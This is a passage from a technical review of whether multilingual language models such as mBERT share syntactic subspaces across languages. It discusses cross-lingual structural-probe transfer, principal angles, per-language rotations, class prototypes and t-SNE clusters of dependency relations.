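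DSpr. can stay high while many links are lost, because a sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs of words but only 19 links.

Suppose that seven words, A to G, form a path in which each word is linked to the next, so A is one link from B, two from C, and six from G. A transferred probe gets every distance right except that it puts A 1.6 units from B and 1.4 units from C. The spanning tree now links A to C instead of B, and UUAS drops from 100% to 83%. But only A's two nearest neighbours have swapped places in its ranking of the other six words, so the rank correlation for A is still .94. If small errors of this kind occur throughout a sentence, the probe will get many links wrong but still rank the distances between words roughly correctly.

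A probe fitted on Arabic seems to find roughly which words of a French sentence are close together in the tree, but it often fails to identify which of two nearby words is the head. Word order alone could not produce this result, because the chain, which ranks words only by how far apart they are in the sentence, has a lower DSpr. than the transferred probe in all 110 language pairs.

DSpr. is arguably the more relevant score for judging whether languages share a subspace, because it is closer to what the probe was fitted to do. It is also easier to do well on, and finding a subspace that holds only the coarse layout of a sentence is a weaker result than finding one that holds its grammatical links. The claim that two languages share a syntactic subspace is much safer when both scores support it, as they do for Spanish and French.

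### The two directions of a pair

A probe fitted on Spanish gets 74.3% of the links right in French, and one fitted on French gets 75.8% right in Spanish, so accuracy is nearly the same in both directions. It differs more for some other pairs. A probe fitted on English gets 65.3% right in Arabic, but one fitted on Arabic gets only 47.2% right in English, which is below the baseline.

Differences in the baselines explain some individual results. Transfer from English to Chinese scores 51.1% and from Chinese to English 50.5%, but the first is 6.9 points above its baseline and the second 6.9 points below, because the baseline is 44.2% for Chinese and 57.4% for English. Between Finnish and Chinese, by contrast, the scores differ by 11.1 points (59.2% for Finnish and 48.1% for Chinese), but the gains over the baselines differ by only 0.4 points.

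Unequal baselines do not explain the asymmetry in general. Over the 55 pairs of languages, the two directions differ by 7.0 points on average. If the baselines caused this difference, subtracting them should shrink it, but it grows slightly, to 8.0 points. For English and Arabic, the stronger baselines are almost equal (57.4% and 57.1%), so subtracting them leaves the 18-point gap nearly unchanged.

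The comparison depends heavily on the baseline, which is the chain for Arabic and the untrained copy for English. Measured against the chain in both languages, transfer from English to Arabic gains 8.2 points and transfer from Arabic to English gains 5.7. In Arabic trees, 57.1% of links join adjacent words, compared with 41.5% in English, so any probe that favours neighbouring words has an advantage in Arabic.

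The asymmetry seems to depend more on the individual languages than on how they are paired. English averages 65.6% as a source and 56.8% as a target, while Arabic averages 51.9% as a source and 64.0% as a target. Overlap between subspaces cannot explain this alone, because the principal angles between two subspaces are the same in either order. The probes may differ in quality, or one language's tree directions may be nearly contained in another's. In the second case, a probe fitted on the language with more directions would cover both languages, while a probe fitted on the other would miss some directions. Nobody has tested this for mBERT, and the scores fit either explanation.

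### More languages and other models

*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) provides the transfer matrix, which covers thirteen languages, including Basque, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, but only one older model, mBERT. The probe adds a second matrix that predicts each word's grammatical relation, which lets it find the root and point every link away from it. It attached an average of 67% of words to the right head when tested on the language it was fitted on, and about 38% when tested on a different one.

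That drop looks much worse than the one from 76.8% to 60.7% in Chi and colleagues' work, but the two aren't directly comparable. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues required the correct direction for each link and included punctuation, and they compared their probe with a full parser instead of a chain or an untrained model. The parser, for which they retrained all of mBERT, fell from 91% to 52%. Both systems kept about 57% of their within-language score, so poor transfer between distant languages is not limited to linear probes. The probe's scores also correlated closely with the parser's (.94) over all 169 combinations of training and test language, although thirteen of these are within-language combinations, where both systems do well, which raises the correlation.

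Guarasci, Silvestri and colleagues (2022), in *BERT syntactic transfer*, likewise found transfer in mBERT among Italian, French and English, with better results between the more closely related languages. The closest thing to a replication in a different model is *Probing Cross-lingual Transfer of XLM Multi-language Model* (Guarasci, Silvestri and Esposito, 2024), which fitted a structural probe to vectors from XLM, another multilingual model, and reported better transfer than earlier work had found in mBERT.

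For XLM-R, the model that largely replaced mBERT in multilingual research, the evidence covers only probes trained and tested on the same language. *Sort by Structure* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) probed XLM-R, mBERT and the newer RemBERT for syntax trees in this way in nine languages. A full parser trained on the models' unchanged vectors did better with mBERT than with XLM-R in seven of the nine languages, and did worst with RemBERT in most. When the whole model was retrained along with the parser, however, RemBERT beat the other two multilingual models in seven languages. A newer model may therefore score lower on a transfer test simply because its trees are harder to read out.

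There are very few direct replications on decoders. The structural-probe studies by Chen and Chin and Diego-Simón and colleagues cover large decoders but only in English. *Investigating the Structural Properties of Linguistic Biases in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work relating the geometry of language representations to transfer covered only encoders such as mBERT. It finds that syntactically related languages have more similar representations in decoders too, but it compares the vectors of translated words and sentences and does not transfer a tree probe. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) finds that in multilingual models, the internal structure of low-resource languages diverged from that of English even though their vectors had high cosine similarity to the English ones, which suggests that similar vectors are not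 enough to show shared structure.

The closest evidence from recent decoders comes from probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested five models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. It first confirmed that probes worked within each of the non-English languages studied, then found that probes fitted only on English transferred to those languages. Transfer was again unequal in *Llama-3.2-1B*, where *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that probes fitted on other languages transferred less well than probes fitted on English, and attributed this to a representation dominated by English. In the mBERT matrix, by contrast, English is no better a source than German, French or Czech.

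A grammaticality probe makes a single yes-or-no judgement, so its transfer shows that some grammatical information lies along shared directions in decoders, but not that whole trees have the same geometry across languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* goes further in one respect, finding that a subspace from one language could also control the same construction in another. No published study appears to have repeated the full matrix of tree-distance probes on a large decoder.

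## One subspace, overlapping subspaces or rotated copies

A probe fitted on French finds about three quarters of the links in Spanish, so mBERT must use some of the same directions for both languages. It could use all the same directions or share only some of them. It could also arrange the words of both languages in the same way but along different directions. People might call any of these a shared syntax, but they predict different results.

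### Three arrangements

If all languages share one subspace, their tree distances lie along the same directions. In the strictest version, the directions also have the same weights, so a single $B^\top B$ is right for every language. If the subspaces partly overlap, each language shares some directions with the others and has some of its own.

If the subspaces are rotated copies, each language has its own directions, but the geometry within them is the same. An orthogonal map $R$ of the whole 768-dimensional space then turns a probe for English into a probe for French:

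$$B_{\text{fr}} = B_{\text{en}}R .$$

Unlike the $Q$ that cancels out of the probe's distances, $R$ turns vectors before the projection, so it determines which directions the probe keeps.

For example, if mBERT encoded English trees along axes 1 to 3 and French trees along axes 4 to 6, swapping the two sets of axes would map the French trees into the English subspace. The English probe would then recover the French trees perfectly.

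The table shows what to expect from each arrangement, assuming that the rotation moves each language's subspace to an unrelated part of the space.

| Test | One subspace | Partial overlap | Rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on another language | Nearly as good as the language's own probe | Intermediate | As bad as a probe on unrelated directions |
| Principal angles | Near zero | Smaller than chance, above zero | At chance |
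| One probe for all languages | No loss | Some loss | Large loss, unless the probe has room for every copy |
| Common weights, own rotation for each language | No loss | No loss if the weights are alike | No loss |

A smaller rotation would leave the copies overlapping, so two languages can fit both of the last two columns.

A structural probe also cannot detect a constant shift between languages. If mBERT added the same vector to every French word, that vector would cancel when the probe subtracts one word's vector from another's. Such shifts do occur in XLM-R. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022), Chang, Tu and Bergen found that 88 languages occupy similar linear subspaces of that model once each language's mean vector is subtracted. Shifts based on these mean vectors were enough to make the model predict words in a different language. The subspaces describe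 the word vectors as a whole, not just the part that encodes syntax trees, but the result shows that two languages' vectors can be centered in different places and still vary along similar directions.

### Principal angles

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, which gives $k$ angles for two $k$-dimensional subspaces. In practice, the angles are computed from two matrices, $U$ and $W$, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace. The singular values of $U^\top W$ are the cosines of the angles.

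If English uses axes 1, 2 and 3 and French uses axes 1, 2 and 4, the principal angles are 0, 0 and 90 degrees. Their mean is 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians. The mean is 0 for identical subspaces and 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, for perpendicular ones.

In 2020, Chi and colleagues computed the mean principal angle between the probes for each pair of their eleven languages. It ranged from 0.94 radians (54 degrees) for Spanish and French to 1.08 (62 degrees) for Czech and Chinese, and averaged 1.03 (59 degrees) over all 55 pairs. Even the probes for Spanish and French, which transfer to each other better than any other pair, are closer to perpendicular than to identical. The claim that one subspace serves all languages, taken literally, is therefore false of these probes.

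### The chance level

Whether 59 degrees is a large angle depends on how close two unrelated subspaces would be. In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, but two fairly large random subspaces always come somewhat close to each other.

To find out how close, take a random unit vector in $n$ dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an expected value of $1/n$. The squared length of its projection onto a fixed $k$-dimensional subspace is the sum of $k$ such terms, so its expected value is $k/n$. Now take $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span a second, random subspace. The squared lengths of their projections onto the first subspace add up to the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles. The mean squared cosine is therefore

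$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1k\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_r\right]=\frac kn .$$

The typical angle is the one whose squared cosine equals $k/n$. Chi and colleagues averaged the angles themselves, which gives a slightly higher chance level. The table lists both values for mBERT's 768 dimensions.

| Rank $k$ | $k/n$ | Typical angle | Mean angle expected by chance | Observed average (1.03) is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
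| 32 | .042 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 0.36 |
| 64 | .083 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 0.29 |
| 128 | .167 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.17 |

Chi and colleagues do not state the rank of the probes whose angles they compared. It was probably more than 32, because they mention reducing the dimension to 32 for their later visualisations, and they used a maximum rank of 128 when comparing layers. At any of the three ranks, all 55 pairs are closer than chance, including Czech and Chinese. The observed average would equal chance at a rank of about 240. But the overlap depends heavily on the rank. At rank 32, the average pair is about a quarter of the way from chance to identity, and at rank 128 only about a seventh.

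Very different sets of angles can also have the same mean. At rank 128, the mean would be 1.03 radians (59 degrees) if about 20 directions coincided exactly and the others were no closer than chance, or if all 128 angles were 59 degrees. A small core of shared directions would explain why transfer works as well as it does despite the large angles, but checking this requires the individual angles, and Chi and colleagues published only the means.

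Principal angles may understate how much the important directions overlap. Probes gain almost nothing from dimensions beyond the first 64 to 128, so a probe of rank 128 may include many directions that barely affect its distances. Principal angles ignore the probe's weights, so these directions count as much as the important ones. Two probes fitted on different halves of the same French treebank might therefore also span subspaces that are far from identical. The angle between those subspaces would be the natural baseline for the angle between French and Spanish, but Chi and colleagues do not report one.

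Other factors could make the angles too small. Random subspaces are equally likely to lie in any direction, whereas a trained model's word vectors vary much more along some directions than others. Two probes might favour the same high-variance directions even if they were trained to detect different properties. If all eleven probes started training from the same random matrix, directions that training hardly changed would also coincide. Comparing these probes with probes for a property unrelated to syntax would help separate these effects from shared grammar.

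### Do closer subspaces transfer better?

If the angles reflect real overlap, languages with closer subspaces should transfer better to each other. For each target language, Chi and colleagues ranked the source languages by transfer score and by how close their subspaces were to the target's. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.78 for UUAS and 0.82 for DSpr.

These figures are somewhat too high because the rankings include the target language itself, which always comes first in both, with an angle of zero and the best score. Leaving it out lowers the averages to about 0.71 and 0.76.

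The relation also varies by language. When the target language is excluded as a source, the UUAS correlation is about 0.9 for English but only about 0.2 for Chinese. Czech has the subspace farthest from the Chinese one, yet it is the second-best source for Chinese. The angles span only 8 degrees, so small errors can easily change the ranking.

In 2022, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested whether the angles between mBERT probes of rank 128 could predict how well a full parser trained on one of thirteen languages would work on another. Angles between structural probes correlated with the parser's accuracy at .68 when a link's label also had to be correct, and at .60 when labels were ignored. Angles between probes for grammatical relations did slightly better (.73 and .65). A simple comparison of the languages' catalogued grammatical features did better still (.86 and .80), and the probes'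 own transfer scores did best.

Even so, the graded relation supports partial overlap. If the languages had unrelated rotated copies, all the angles would be near chance, and no pair would transfer well.

### A separate rotation for each language

Limisiewicz and Mareček tested the idea of rotated copies in 2021 with their orthogonal probe, which separates the rotation from the weights. They fitted it to nine languages under three conditions. In the first, each language had its own rotation and weights. In the second, the languages shared weights but had separate rotations. In the third, they shared both.

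The average loss of .015 in DSpr. from sharing both came mostly from Chinese, Basque and Arabic. Indonesian lost .013, and the other five languages lost .007 or less. With separate rotations, the average loss disappeared, and no score changed by more than .003.

Limisiewicz and Mareček concluded that languages similar to English need no transformation, because mBERT encodes their syntax in a common space. Separate rotations helped for the other languages, and they took this as a sign that the representations are isomorphic, meaning they have the same geometry up to a rotation.

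The small loss from sharing everything is evidence of considerable overlap, but the shared probe could use all 768 dimensions, which left room for directions that only one or two languages need. The hold-one-out parsing test is more informative because the probe is not trained on the target language. Limisiewicz and Mareček also ran it with separate rotations, and with up to 1,000 parsed sentences from the target language added. The table gives the percentage of words attached to the right head, first for a shared rotation and then for separate ones.

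| Target sentences | Chinese | Basque | Slovene | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.9 / 34.4 | 58.8 / 39.1 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 64.6 / 37.3 |
| 10 | 53.1 / 37.0 | 58.5 / 39.6 | 70.9 / 35.8 | 65.0 / 40.2 |
| 50 | 53.6 / 45.1 | 59.1 / 50.0 | 70.4 / 55.1 | 65.0 / 49.3 |
| 100 | 53.7 / 50.3 | 60.2 / 56.1 | 70.5 / 60.0 | 64.8 / 52.9 |
| 1,000 | 57.2 / 60.6 | 63.5 / 66.0 | 72.4 / 72.8 | 66.1 / 63.8 |

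A separate rotation can't be trained without target sentences, so the second figures in the top row show roughly how a probe does when it has suitable weights but applies them to the wrong directions. The shared rotation beats the separate one by 18 to 35 points in these four languages, and by 17 in Arabic. This is strong evidence against the claim that mBERT keeps the languages in unrelated rotated copies, because the directions learned from the other eight languages would then be no better than arbitrary ones.

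With 1,000 sentences, separate rotations score 3.4 points higher in Chinese and 2.5 points higher in Basque, about the same in Slovene, and still lower in Finnish. Chinese and Basque thus seem to have some syntactic directions, or at least some weights, that the other languages do not supply. Neither kind of probe captures everything that can be learned from this much data, since an earlier system that retrained mBERT together with a full parser reached 80.1% in Chinese and 74.8% in Basque with the same number of sentences.

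### Why a free rotation is a weak test

A probe with a separate rotation for each language is almost as flexible as a separate probe for each language, so its success does not show that the languages have the same geometry.

The matrix $B^\top B$, which determines a probe's distances, is symmetric and 768 × 768, so it has 295,296 free parameters. The rotation accounts for 294,528 of them and the weights for the remaining 768. Giving all languages the same weights but separate rotations therefore removes only about 0.3% of each language's free parameters.

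The languages still have to share the list of weights, which sets how many directions the probe uses and how much it stretches each one. Even that requirement is easy to meet, because all the treebanks follow the same annotation scheme and the probe has to reproduce tree distances of similar sizes in each. The test would fail if, say, Chinese needed 300 directions and English 50, but not merely because the two languages' trees were organised differently within 140 directions.

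The test doesn't require the languages to be in the same model, either. Two models trained separately on English and French could pass if their vectors had the same length and their probes needed similar weights. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fits rotations and more flexible maps between separately trained monolingual models in nine languages. Those models never had a common space, so a good fit would show similar geometry without shared directions.

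A stricter test would specify which points in one language must map to which points in the other. A rotation preserves distances, so it can match two sets of labelled points only if the distances within the two sets already agree.

### Matching classes of words

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Are Structural Concepts Universal in Transformer Language Models?*, ran a test of this kind on 43 languages in mBERT and 20 in the decoder LLaMA 7B. They used the classes that UD defines for all languages, such as nouns, verbs, subjects and objects, instead of tree distances.

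For each language, they fitted a linear map under which words of the same class lie close together. The average position of a class is its prototype, and the map assigns a word to the class with the nearest prototype. If $A$ is the map and $c_k$ the prototype of class $k$, the probability that a word with vector $x$ belongs to that class is

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert Ax-c_k\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{k'}\exp\left(-\lVert Ax-c_{k'}\rVert^2\right)} .$$

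The prototypes give each language a small set of points with known counterparts in every other language. Xu and colleagues left out classes with fewer than 20 examples because their averages would be unreliable.

They compared the prototypes in two ways. Representational similarity analysis lists the distances between all pairs of prototypes in each language and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. The correlation is higher if, for example, nouns are close to proper nouns and far from verbs in both Finnish and Arabic. This method requires no fitting, and rotating either language's prototypes doesn't change the result. Procrustes analysis finds the orthogonal map that brings the prototypes of one language closest to their counterparts in the other, then measures how much of their variance the map explains.

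High scores alone would mean little. A map trained to separate classes tends to push them all apart, and if all the prototypes were equally far from one another, a rotation could match them in any order. Xu and colleagues therefore used three scrambled baselines. In the first, they shuffled the prototypes of one language, so that nouns might correspond to verbs. In the second, they replaced each prototype with a random word of the same class, and in the third, with a random word of any class. The first baseline is the most informative because it keeps the same points and destroys only the correspondence between them.

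The real prototypes matched significantly better than all three baselines, for both word classes and grammatical relations, and an orthogonal map could approximately align the prototypes. This is much better evidence of a common geometry than a shared list of weights is, and it covers many more languages than the tree-distance experiments. The evidence from LLaMA is weaker because the linear maps identified classes less successfully there, especially grammatical relations.

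Two languages' prototypes could need a rotation to line up even if mBERT uses exactly the same directions for both languages. Like the structural probe, Xu and colleagues' classifier depends only on distances, so rotating a map's output leaves its predictions unchanged. The experiment therefore supports a common internal geometry, but it cannot distinguish one subspace from rotated copies.

The classes are also much coarser than trees. That subjects are farther from determiners than from objects in two languages does not show whether the model connects each subject with the right verb. And because the maps were trained on the same UD labels in every language, part of the shared geometry may reflect which labels are easy to confuse.

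Xu and colleagues also tried to align new languages using a few labelled sentences. They first trained a small nonlinear network on 28 languages, then learned a linear map for each new language. Across 30 low-resource languages, average accuracy on word classes was 56.6% with no labelled sentences and 62.5% with 50, and more sentences brought little improvement. Limisiewicz and Mareček needed 100 to 1,000 sentences to learn a useful rotation. The difference may be partly because Xu and colleagues' map works in a 32-dimensional space and has 1,024 entries, whereas a rotation of the full space has almost 300 times as many free parameters.

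### Evidence from newer models

*Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* compares internal geometry without fitting a map between languages. For each sentence, it builds a tree by linking the tokens (words or pieces of words) whose vectors are closest, then counts the changes needed to turn the English tree into the tree of its translation. Rotating one language's vectors would leave its trees unchanged, so rotated copies should need few changes.

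In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the trees for German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian were fairly similar to the English ones. The low-resource languages that diverged from English were Aranese, Guarani and Jinghpaw, although their average sentence vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the English ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect from rotated copies, since these languages lie close to English but seem to be arranged differently internally.

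Much of this difference may come from how the models split words. Gemma's tokeniser splits the average sentence into 27 tokens in English, 35 in German and 55 in Jinghpaw. Turning a 27-token tree into a 55-token one takes at least 28 insertions, and the measure divides the number of changes by the size of the larger tree. Jinghpaw would therefore get a distance of at least about 0.5 even if the model arranged its sentences as much like English as possible, compared with about 0.2 for German. The trees also summarise which vectors are close together and need not resemble parse trees, so the study is only indirect evidence about syntactic subspaces.

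Experiments that transfer a probe or an intervention without rotating it test more directly whether languages use the same directions. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* found that fewer probes succeeded across languages than within one language in all five models, but that some succeeded across languages in each model, as partial overlap predicts. Sharing was most consistent in the Llama models, which were trained explicitly on multilingual text. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* likewise found that subspaces from one language worked in another, for three constructions in four models. Neither result could occur if the languages used unrelated rotated copies.

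### The same subspace with different directions inside it

Even two languages with exactly the same subspace may use it differently. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, produced a clear case of this in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no symbols in common.

The model came to represent answers in the two languages in almost the same eight-dimensional subspace of its 128 dimensions. The mean cosine of the principal angles was .944, compared with .211 for random subspaces and .216 for the same language in separately trained models. The model also relied on this subspace in both languages. When Riemenschneider and Frank removed the directions found in one language, accuracy in the other fell by 99 percentage points.

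But the same number had unrelated directions in the two languages. The average cosine similarity between matching answers was .015. A classifier trained in one language to recognise sums equal to zero was 49% accurate in the other, no better than chance.

The numbers can be relabelled in 12,656 ways that keep every sum correct, so addition alone does not tie a symbol in one language to its counterpart in the other. When the model also had to learn which of two numbers was larger, only one labelling remained possible. The similarity between matching answers then rose to .843 and the classifier's accuracy in the other language rose to 78%, while the overlap between the subspaces hardly changed (.924).

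Arithmetic is very different from syntax, and mBERT has many more clues to which items correspond, including names and other words shared across languages. But the distinction also applies to structural probes. If French used the same axes as English in a different order, with equal weights, an English probe would still recover French trees and the principal angles would all be zero, even though an English subject might point in the same direction as a French adjective. Ruling this out requires comparing the directions of individual links after the projection.

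## Clusters of grammatical relations inside the subspace

To find out whether mBERT uses the same direction for subjects in English and in French, one has to treat each link of a tree as an arrow instead of a distance. In 2020, Chi and colleagues computed a difference vector for every link in their treebanks:

$$v = B(h_{\text{head}} - h_{\text{dep}}) .$$

Each grammatical link is represented by the arrow from the dependent to its head after the projection. In "The old dog slept", with the four words at the points used earlier, the determiner link is (−1, 0, 0), the adjective link is (0, −1, 0) and the subject link is (0, 0, 1). If French uses the axes in the same order, "Le chien noir dormait" has the same three vectors. If French swaps the first two axes, its adjective link is (−1, 0, 0), the same as the English determiner link.

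The comparison only works if both languages go through the same probe, because each probe's output can be rotated freely.

### What fitting does to directions

The probe never receives relation labels. Its loss only pushes the squared distance between linked words towards 1, and nothing in it makes subject links in different sentences point in the same direction. Chi and colleagues therefore argue that any grouping by relation cannot come from the probe memorising labels.

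Fitting does have some effect on direction, because a perfect fit makes all the links in a sentence perpendicular to one another. The loss therefore helps to separate relations that occur in the same sentence.

The loss also works against a single direction for each relation. In "The dog chased the cat", if both determiner links are the same vector, the two articles are exactly as far apart as the two nouns. Their squared distance is then 2, although their tree distance is 4. The error is small, since the other nine distances can all be exact and the spanning tree is still correct, but no sentence that uses a relation twice can have both perfect clusters and perfect distances. The loss therefore does not produce tight clusters across many sentences by itself. It might produce a split within a relation, since a probe can lower its loss by giving the first article in a sentence a different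 direction from the later ones.

### What a t-SNE plot can show

Chi and colleagues used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to look for clusters. For each point, t-SNE converts the distances to the other points into probabilities that they are its neighbours, which fall steeply with distance. It then moves the points in the plane until the probabilities computed from their positions there match the original ones as closely as possible.

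Well-separated round clusters in the data reliably appear in a t-SNE plot, but the plot can also show clusters that barely exist in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that data with almost no separation can produce exactly the same plot as strongly clustered data, because adding a constant to all squared distances leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged. For example, if points are 1 apart within a cluster and 2 apart between clusters, the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to each makes the distances 10.05 and 10.20, and t-SNE draws the same plot even though they are now nearly equal. The paper also proves that t-SNE plots cannot show extreme outliers, and reports that points far from everything else often end up inside a cluster.

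A wide gap between subjects and objects in a plot is therefore no evidence of a wide gap in the subspace. The plot is better evidence of which links are nearest neighbours, since the weakly separated data in the proof keep their original order of distances. A silhouette score could measure the separation directly by comparing each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. Chi and colleagues did not report this score for their vectors.

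### Three plots

Chi and colleagues used 32-dimensional probes for all their plots. They chose fewer dimensions than in their other experiments to suit t-SNE and to filter out more of the information unrelated to syntax.

The first plot shows English and French links projected with a probe fitted only on English. Links with the same UD label form clusters that include both languages. This is the most direct evidence that the two languages share directions for the same relations, because the probe was fitted without any French trees.

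They then projected Spanish links with a probe fitted on the other ten languages and again found clusters, with fairly fine distinctions. The plot contains only Spanish, so it shows that directions learned from other languages separate Spanish relations, but not that Spanish subjects point the same way as, say, Finnish ones.

The largest plot has 100,000 links from all eleven languages, projected with the joint probe. It leaves out punctuation and shows the 11 most common remaining relations, which make up 79% of all links. Here too, links with the same label clustered together across languages. Like the joint probe's scores, this plot is weaker evidence of sharing than a transfer test, but it gives the most detailed view of the clusters.

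Because t-SNE plots can mislead, Chi and colleagues redrew the English–French plot at four perplexity settings, from 5 to 50. Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. The clusters appeared at all four settings, so they don't depend on one particular setting, though the result of Bergam and colleagues holds for every perplexity.

### Agreement and disagreement with UD

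The table compares UD's categories with the groups that Chi and colleagues described.

| Words | In UD | In the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects and direct objects | Two relations | Two groups |
| Dummy subjects ("It is cold", French "Il faudrait") | A relation of their own | A group of their own |
| Indirect objects | A relation of their own | Together with direct objects |
| Other nouns attached to a verb, such as "garden" in "plays in the garden" | One relation | Mostly with subjects near the start of a sentence, otherwise with objects |
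| Adjectives | One relation | One group before the noun, another after it (French "applications domestiques") |
| Determiners | One relation | Definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives apart |
| Negation ("not" and its Farsi and Chinese counterparts) | Part of the adverbial modifiers | A group of its own |
| "who" in "the man who is hungry" and "that" in "I know that she saw me" | A subject and a subordinating marker | One group |

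Some of the disagreements follow distinctions that linguists recognise. Version 1 of UD had a separate relation for negation, which version 2 dropped. "Who" and "that" have different functions in the two examples, but both introduce a subordinate clause. The four kinds of determiner also differ in meaning and, in many languages, in grammar.

Other groups follow word order. Definite articles at the start of a sentence form a separate group from other definite articles, although no grammar would treat them as having different relations. The Stanford AI Lab blog post suggests that mBERT groups the nouns attached to a verb by whether they come before or after it. This would explain the indirect objects and the third kind of noun in the table, but it would also mean that the separation of subjects from objects, the most impressive agreement with UD, partly reflects word order.

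Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, used a different method and also found that BERT's categories only partly match UD's. They examined attention heads, which determine how much each word's vector draws on every other word. Individual heads tended to follow particular grammatical relations, but these often did not correspond one-to-one to UD relations. Some were more specific and others more general, as in the plots.

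Even without labels, the difference vectors depend on the UD annotation scheme because, as the blog post acknowledges, UD determines which pairs of words are linked. For example, UD makes "garden" the head of "in the garden", so the plots contain an arrow from "in" to "garden" and cannot show what would appear if "in" were the head.

### Category, word or position

A cluster in a plot may reflect a grammatical category that mBERT represents, but it may also reflect which words are involved or their positions in the sentence.

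Word identity could explain these clusters, because the difference vector contains the dependent's own vector. If the subspace keeps any information about which word the dependent is, links from "the" will resemble one another regardless of what mBERT represents about determiners. Articles, possessives and negation are the easiest groups to explain this way, since each language expresses them with a handful of words. Spelling alone cannot explain groups that span languages, since "not" shares no letters with its Chinese counterpart, but the two words share a meaning that could still place them together.

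A stricter test would compare one word's links across several functions. English "that" is a determiner in "that dog", a subject in "the dog that slept" and a subordinating marker in "I know that she saw me". If its links separate by function, word identity cannot be the reason. Another test is to run a probe on mBERT's input vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, to measure how much the probe can predict from word identity alone. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) includes this baseline for labelled trees.

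Parts of speech are another simple explanation for the clusters. *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (2026) examines older-style word vectors, which stay the same in every sentence but have a separate version for each grammatical relation. The study subtracts each word's average vector to control for word identity. In all four sets of vectors, the overall arrangement of the relations strongly followed the parts of speech of the surrounding words. No transformer was involved, so relations can be arranged this way without a model that analyses sentences. Determiners and adjectives can form separate groups just because they are different parts of speech. Subjects and objects are a better test, since both usually link a noun to a verb.

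Position could still separate these two. Suppose one direction in the subspace tracks how far along the sentence a word is. Subtracting the dependent from the head then gives a positive value when the dependent comes first and a negative value when it comes second. Any relation that allows both orders would split in two, as adjectives do, and subjects would separate from objects in any language that puts the verb between them. Farsi usually puts both before the verb, so a clear separation among Farsi links alone would be evidence against this explanation. To test it on adjectives, one could compare the same French adjective before and after a noun. Probes recover French adjectives about equally well on either side of the noun, so the split does not seem to stop them from finding the links.

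Chen and Chin applied controls of this kind to their finding that English probes place an embedded subject closer to its verb after "think" than after "expect". The difference might have come from the meanings of the two main verbs, so they kept the main verb fixed and varied only the clause after it. The ordering of the distances stayed the same in all 13 models. They then replaced the main verb's internal representation with one from a different question, without changing the words they measured. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved the embedded subject closer to one of two words and farther from the other, as their account predicted. Nobody appears to have tested the multilingual clusters as strictly.

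### Controls for the plots

Chi and colleagues repeated the English–French plot with vectors from the untrained copy of mBERT and a probe fitted to them. Many clusters formed around individual words, with separate clusters for English "for" and French "pour". Clusters with the same grammatical function in the two languages hardly overlapped. Training must therefore have produced the multilingual groups, but this result doesn't show whether mBERT learned shared grammar or shared word meanings.

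In another control, they replaced the probe with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most and uses no parse trees. They reduced the difference vectors to 32 dimensions and plotted them with t-SNE. The major groups remained, as did many fine distinctions, such as the one between common nouns and pronouns. Much of the grouping is therefore present in mBERT's vectors without a syntactic probe.

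With PCA, however, subjects and objects overlapped, and adjectives after the noun split into several clusters, each mostly from one language. PCA also produced small single-language clusters with no common syntactic meaning, mainly in Chinese, Arabic, Farsi and Indonesian. The probe therefore seems to remove information about individual languages and make the grammatical groups easier to see.

Finally, they kept the probe but used PCA instead of t-SNE to plot its 32-dimensional output in two dimensions. No pattern was visible. This neither confirms nor refutes the clusters, because even the ideal geometry would produce much the same result. If 11 equally common relations each had their own perpendicular direction, their average positions would vary equally along 10 dimensions, and a two-dimensional plot could show only a fifth of that variation.

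Chi and colleagues described their work on relations as only a qualitative study and left it to others to measure the agreement with UD.

### Reading relations from angles

In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) measured how well a link's direction identifies its relation in English. They used the angles between links to calculate how often two links with the same relation are better aligned than two links with different relations. This score, the AUC, is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

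The AUC was 74% with the output of an ordinary structural probe and 80% with the model's raw vectors. Diego-Simón and colleagues concluded that the structural probe does not by itself make relation types easier to distinguish. They suggested that the raw vectors did better because words with the same part of speech lie close together, and part of speech is a good clue to the relation.

This result and the plots can both be right, even though the probe separated subjects from objects better than PCA did in the plots. The AUC tests whether each relation has one direction, while the plots show whether links have neighbours of the same kind. Suppose that a relation consists of two tight groups of equal size, such as adjectives before and after the noun, with perpendicular directions. A t-SNE plot will show two clear clusters, but half of the pairs within the relation are no better aligned than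 pairs from different relations, so the AUC for this relation is only 75%. The models and languages also differ, so the English scores do not show how well the measure would work for mBERT.

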